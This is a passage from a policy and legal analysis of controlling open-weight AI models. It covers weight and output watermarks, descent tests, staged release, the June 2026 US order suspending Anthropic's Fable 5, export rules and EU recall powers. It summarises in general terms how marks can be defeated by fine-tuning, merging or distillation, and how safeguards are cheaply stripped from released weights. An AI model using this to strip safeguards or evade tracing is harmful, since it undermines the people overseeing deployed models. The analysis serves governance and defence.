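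Comparing weights also requires access to both sets of weights, so outsiders could not have used this test on Composer 2, which Cursor offered as a service. The test works only on derivatives whose developers publish the weights, which excludes many commercial ones.

### Marks in weights and outputs

A developer can make its model easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that someone with the right key can detect. One method for text uses a secret key to make half of the possible words slightly more likely at each point. In ordinary text, about half the words would be favoured ones. Fewer than one ordinary 200-word passage in 50,000 would contain 130 or more by chance, so that many would suggest a watermark. Short or heavily edited passages are harder to judge.

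What survives depends on where the developer puts the mark:

| Technique | What the tester looks for | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark added by the program that generates the output | A pattern in the output | Whoever runs the copy can switch the program's marking off |
| Output mark trained into the weights | A pattern in the output | Fine-tuning, merging, quantisation and pruning (deleting some weights) can each make it undetectable |
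| Signature hidden in the weights | A pattern in the numbers themselves | Some signatures survive serious attempts at removal, but distillation or a combination of changes can defeat them |
| Descent test, with no mark | Similarity too close to be chance | Merging, distillation and deliberate concealment |

The table follows the review by Casper and colleagues, who add that researchers have no standard test of how well marks survive realistic combinations of changes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) says that people can defeat both descent tests and marks in weights "with some effort". Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI publishes the weights of its own GLM models.

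These weaknesses limit what is technically feasible under California's disclosure rules. A developer can mark what its own service produces and ship software that marks the output of downloaded copies. But nobody has shown that a developer can make those marks survive changes by someone determined to remove them, so the rules will mostly identify content from people who have no reason to hide its origin.

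Reliable tracing would only partly strengthen the case for holding modifiers responsible, because a descent test may show that a dangerous model came from Llama without showing who changed it. If everyone downloads the same file, a mark in that file identifies only the developer's release. A developer that supplies weights privately could put a different mark in each customer's copy and use it to trace a leak. For a public download, someone would still have to connect the altered file to a person through an account on a download site, a payment or a company's announcement.

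Tracing might be more useful to developers defending themselves. If a victim blames a developer for a harmful model, the developer could use a descent test to show that the model was not based on the developer's weights. If it was, the test would confirm that, and the parties would still have to argue about who caused the fault.

Another kind of tracing would use cryptographic proofs to check a developer's claims about its own training. In principle, a developer could prove that it left certain data out without revealing the data it used. A regulator that required filtering could then check compliance without inspecting the data or taking the developer's word. Casper and colleagues report that such proofs still require far too much computation for training runs with billions of parameters and trillions of pieces of data.

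### How widely altered versions circulate

According to Casper and colleagues, people have published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. These are probably a few per cent at most of the text-generation models on Hugging Face, but a small number of files can account for much of a problem. Altered versions of open-weight image models, for example, have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

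New models spread quickly. Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. By the time anyone discovers a serious fault in one, many people may already have a copy.

Because altered versions circulate, not every user has to pay the costs above. Concordia AI and Z.AI observe that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users then only have to download. If one person spends $80 removing the safeguards and 10,000 people use the result, the cost is less than a cent per user. The difficulty of finding and running the altered version is then the public's main protection from casual misusers. That difficulty can be considerable for the largest models, which need expensive hardware, but a host could remove this obstacle by offering the altered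 model as a service.

This makes download sites more important, since removing a file hinders casual users even though existing copies remain. The site can control future downloads by removing the file, but the developer can only ask it to do so.

Hosting sites often don't know enough about the models they host to police them well. Casper and colleagues report that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to identify and remove models that break their content policies. Testing thousands of models for dangerous behaviour is expensive, and uploaders' descriptions are unreliable. Concordia AI and Z.AI note that people who upload derivatives do not reliably preserve the restrictions that the developer attached to the original model.

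A site can easily recognise an exact copy of a file it has removed, but even slight fine-tuning produces a different file. Despite their errors, descent tests could flag new uploads that closely resemble the removed model for staff to examine. The most useful arrangement would therefore combine a developer's knowledge of its model with a site's power to remove files, as the fourth view recommends. California's duty on download sites covers only missing disclosures, so it would not require a site to look for models without safeguards.

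### Releasing a model in stages

A developer that cannot rely on safeguards or tracing after publishing a model's weights can keep control for longer by widening access gradually. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from the framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI wrote together, and it does not show how demanding the evaluations were or whether they changed anything.

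Even with a staged release, the developer loses control of the model once it publishes the weights, so the value of staging depends on what the developer learns beforehand. Vetted partners may find faults that the developer missed, but they are unlikely to behave like criminals. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could also let outsiders fine-tune the hosted model with few restrictions on the data. The developer would then see how people might alter the weights before it loses the ability to respond.

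Concordia AI and Z.AI propose three outcomes for a risk assessment. A developer may publish the weights if the risk is acceptable for the original model and for modified versions, including hostile ones. If the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, the developer should restrict or stage the release. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer should suspend the release. They also recommend a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the assessment has to cover the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights.

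Özcan and colleagues also want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, but they point out a weakness in any voluntary scheme. If one company withholds a model because it considers it too dangerous, and a competitor publishes a similar one after little testing, the first company's decision protects the public only until the competitor's release.

On present evidence, the technical case is strongest for placing duties on developers before they release a model. After release, developers control only the copies they run, because the safeguards that come with the model can be removed cheaply. This is a reason to expect more of developers while they still hold every copy. Tracing is too limited to shift most of the burden to people who modify models, especially when they are anonymous.

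Developers have so far reported doing little of this. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight models released in 2025. Six reports mentioned removing unsafe data, though in some cases this was data used late in training. Only OpenAI's report, for gpt-oss, described tests of hostile fine-tuning. None of the reports, including the one for Z.AI's earlier GLM-4.5, mentioned staged release, tracing or training to resist tampering. Developers may have taken precautions that they did not report, but a court deciding what a reasonable developer does before publishing weights would have few documented examples to compare.

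## What an authority can order before and after release

An order to a developer can achieve only what the developer can do. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within hours nobody could use either. If the department had sent the same letter about a model whose weights had been released, the developer could have deleted its own files, but it could not have stopped other people from using the copies they already had.

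### The order of June 2026

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreigners who worked for Anthropic in the United States. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cites a copy that Bloomberg saw.

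The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the practical effect "a global kill switch". The order worked because the few companies that held authorised copies could cut off access and had a lot to lose by disobeying.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models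 could also find. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials were more interested in punishing a company they were already fighting than worried about the model.

Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June to let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively.

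Access could return in stages only because the model's host could admit some customers and refuse others. Hosting therefore made both the government's decision and the developer's reversible. If officials misjudged Fable 5, their mistake kept users from the model for less than three weeks.

### Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

The order worked in practice, but its legal basis was weak. According to Mayer Brown, the letter cited two powers. One allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to tell a company that particular exports need a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will get them.

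Commerce had often sent such "is informed" letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that foreign military intelligence might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That concern doesn't obviously justify a licence requirement that covers civilians, such as a Canadian accountant.

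It was also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. A person abroad who uses a hosted model sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay where they are. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's export bureau advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill is some evidence that existing law does not cover such access, although legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

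Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely reply that a foreign laboratory could distil the model by training on its answers. The essay finds a close parallel in ordinary software. A programmer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, that an individual answer might itself be controlled technology if someone needed it to build a cyberweapon. On that theory, Commerce could require a licence for dangerous answers, but it could justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters failed to block those answers.

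In a letter of 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice steps that the statute sets out for controls on emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The head of the export bureau told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

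### The same order against published weights

Export law fits weights much better than hosted access. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" because they are the technology itself, and a company that sends a file of weights abroad has exported something in the ordinary sense. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect few people besides the developer's foreign employees.

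The export regulations stop applying to unclassified technology or software once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b should qualify, because its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone pass the files on. A developer that limits redistribution to keep some legal control could leave its model subject to export controls.

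Commerce could try to narrow the exception, which already has a few carve-outs. One keeps certain files for making guns under control even after they are posted online. A similar carve-out for weights would face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme for them. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

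Suppose Commerce overcame these obstacles and sent OpenAI the June letter about gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI could delete the files from its own pages. Commerce could also write to Hugging Face, AWS and other American companies that offer or run the model, and they would have to screen their users or stop. But a researcher in Berlin who downloaded the model last year could keep using it, and a website outside American jurisdiction could keep offering it. OpenAI could not stop either of them, and Commerce would not know whom else to write to.

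An order before publication would be more effective, but it would amount to a ban on open release. An article in Just Security points out that developers subject to export controls would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the model, which would end open access. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". Large data centres are a plausible chokepoint for the biggest models, which few people can run at home, but would be much less useful as one for a model that fits on a laptop.

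Open-weight models can also weaken an order against a hosted model. The four members of Congress asked Commerce whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability that worried the department in Anthropic's. If an open-weight model did, a foreign intelligence service could have downloaded it while Fable 5 was unavailable.

### The export rule of January 2025

The US government had already tried to control the export of weights directly. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered advanced chips and, for the first time, weights. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) explains that a company would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training it had taken at least 10^26 FLOP. Commerce would normally have approved exports to 18 allies and partners,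 including Britain, Japan and Germany, and refused them elsewhere.

The rule exempted published weights, and also any closed model that had taken less computing to train than the most advanced published model. If somebody had published a model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP, every closed model below that level would have become exempt. This was sensible because there is little point in guarding a model when people can download a comparable one. But it also meant that one developer could loosen the controls on all its competitors by publishing a model.

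The weights of a model derived from an open one stayed exempt unless the extra training used more than the higher of two amounts, 2.5×10^25 FLOP or a quarter of the computing used to train the most advanced open model. If that model had taken 5×10^26 FLOP, the limit would have been 1.25×10^26. A company that trained that model further with 1.5×10^26 FLOP and kept the result closed would have needed a licence to send the new weights abroad. That extra training would fall short of the European Commission's one-third threshold, so the company would not become the new version's provider in the EU under that test.

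A company could escape the export control by publishing its weights. The guidelines for approved data centres stated that nothing in them should "prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code", according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The rule also covered models trained abroad on American chips unless their developers published them, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called open release an "escape hatch". CSIS warned that this would encourage countries facing chip limits to turn to open models, which would help China, the largest contributor of such models. *The Open Weight Paradox* also criticises how much AI development the exemption left outside the rule. SB 1047's shutdown duty would have created much the same incentive to publish, since developers could end the duty by giving up control.

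Commerce announced in May 2025 that it had begun to rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. A year later it had not finished, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations on 12 May 2026, although accounts of its end often say that the Trump administration rescinded it. So one month before the letter to Anthropic, Commerce had a detailed control on closed weights that it had told its staff to ignore. Even if the department had enforced that control in June, it would not have stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 through an API.

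### Closed weights on a customer's network

The 2025 rule also covered developers that store closed weights on machines abroad. It would have let companies headquartered in a partner country store controlled weights in many other countries, though not in China, if the building and its staff met certain security standards. The rule required companies to keep the weights on dedicated machines and have an outside assessor certify the facility every year. The facility's operator had to vet staff and limit how fast data could leave.

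The limit on data depended on how long a thief would need to copy the weights. An interface fast enough to send out the whole file within six months could offer only narrow functions, such as answering prompts or fine-tuning. For one terabyte of weights, that speed is about 63 kilobytes per second. A busy chatbot can exceed that, so its operator could not also have let users browse the machine's files through the same connection.

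These conditions placed duties on the data centre's operator as well as the developer, because a developer has little power over a machine it cannot reach. Suppose a foreign bank had held a copy of Fable 5 on its own servers in June 2026. The letter would have stopped Anthropic from sending the bank a new version, but the old one would have kept running. Commerce could also have written to the bank to bar it from passing the weights to anyone else. It is less clear whether Commerce could have made the bank stop using its copy, since continued use is not obviously an export or a transfer.

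Anthropic and the government disagree over whether the company can control its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. If it cannot, an order to Anthropic would affect only future deliveries, and a court or another agency that wanted the existing copies switched off would have to order the Pentagon to do it.

An authority can deal with a copy on a customer's network much more easily than with published weights, even though the developer may have no more technical control over it than over a copy on a stranger's laptop. The authority can find out who holds the copy because the contract names the customer, and the customer usually has an address, assets and a reason to cooperate.

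### Withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

The European Commission has an explicit power to remove a model from the market, which Commerce lacked in June. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Act calls this a request, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that ignore it. The power also covers open-weight models, because the Act's open-source exemption removes only some duties about documents and representatives.

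The Commission would normally investigate first. It can demand documents and evaluate the model, through an API or with access to the source code. Before it requests a measure, it may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue. During that dialogue, a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so it is uncertain exactly what they mean for a model. For a system, withdrawal means preventing further supply. Recall covers any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. Applied to models, the three measures would probably work like this:

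| Measure | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The provider limits who in the EU can use the service | The provider limits downloads from its own pages |
| Withdrawal | The provider stops offering the model to new customers | The provider deletes its files and asks download sites to delete theirs |
| Recall | The provider switches the model off for existing customers | The provider asks holders to stop using their copies, and may offer a replacement |

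Nobody can usefully return a downloaded model, because a person who sent the file back would still have a copy. The words "aiming to achieve" suggest that a provider could comply with a recall by making a serious attempt, such as warning the companies it knows about and publishing corrected weights. Fines also require intention or negligence, so the Commission would struggle to fine a provider merely because strangers kept their copies. It could more easily fine a provider that had published a model with systemic risk without first assessing it properly.

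Article 93 applies only to providers. If a modifier became the provider of its own version, the Commission would need to send it a separate request. If the modifier stayed below the threshold, the new version might have no provider to receive a request, even if the modifier had removed the safeguards that made the original acceptable. National authorities could still act against finished systems built on the model. They can order the companies that supply or use a non-compliant system to correct, withdraw or recall it. Such an order would cover a commercial chatbot but would be little help against a copy on a private machine.

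The Commission does not appear to have publicly used its power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the first four months. Many older models are harder to act against for now, because those on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Review before release

Since published weights are so hard to recall, an authority would do better to examine them before release. The United States set up such a review in 2026. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, President Trump's executive order of 2 June told the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to qualify. Developers would then give the government access up to 30 days before release, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions*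 (2026). The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

The letter to Anthropic followed ten days later, while the agencies were still designing the framework. The framework was due on 1 August, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. On 26 June OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. That is fair for hosted models, because a developer that declines a review now knows what the government may do after launch.

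The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The framework applies to models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced ones, according to the Center for American Progress. In mid-October, Conner still listed as an open question which models it covers. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports, based on a leak, that the framework excludes open-weight models, and suggests that the administration may want more American open-weight models to compete with China's.

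The exclusion followed a campaign by the technology industry. Some officials had accused Chinese developers of training their open-weight models on the outputs of American ones, and had proposed restrictions on the Chinese models. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models, according to an article in Lawfare.

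Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that this campaign "overshot its mark". The article agrees with the companies that banning open models would be a terrible idea, and that these models promote competition by letting businesses adapt them to their own needs. But it argues that open models should still undergo a risk review because their ordinary use can cause foreseeable harm, just as the use of closed models can, and that their developers should have to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

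There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so the government will often have tested a similar capability already. Few open-weight models may match "today's most advanced models." The leading Chinese developers are also unlikely to hand unreleased weights to American intelligence agencies, so a review could delay American developers' models while their Chinese competitors publish freely.

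However, a closed model may pass review partly because of filters and monitoring on the developer's servers. Those safeguards do not come with an open-weight model of similar ability, so the earlier approval is weak evidence that the later release is safe. If a review misses a problem in a hosted model, the government can still have the model withdrawn after launch, as it did with Fable 5 in June. The reported framework therefore leaves out the models for which a review before release matters most.

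Including open-weight models in a voluntary scheme might not achieve much. Developers of hosted models have a reason to cooperate, because the government can disrupt their business after release. Once weights are public, the government has much less leverage over their developer, apart from penalties for publishing them. A review of open-weight models would probably need a legal duty to submit the model and wait for the result before releasing it. In the United States, that duty would have to survive the free-speech challenge that Vagle and Thorlin expect.
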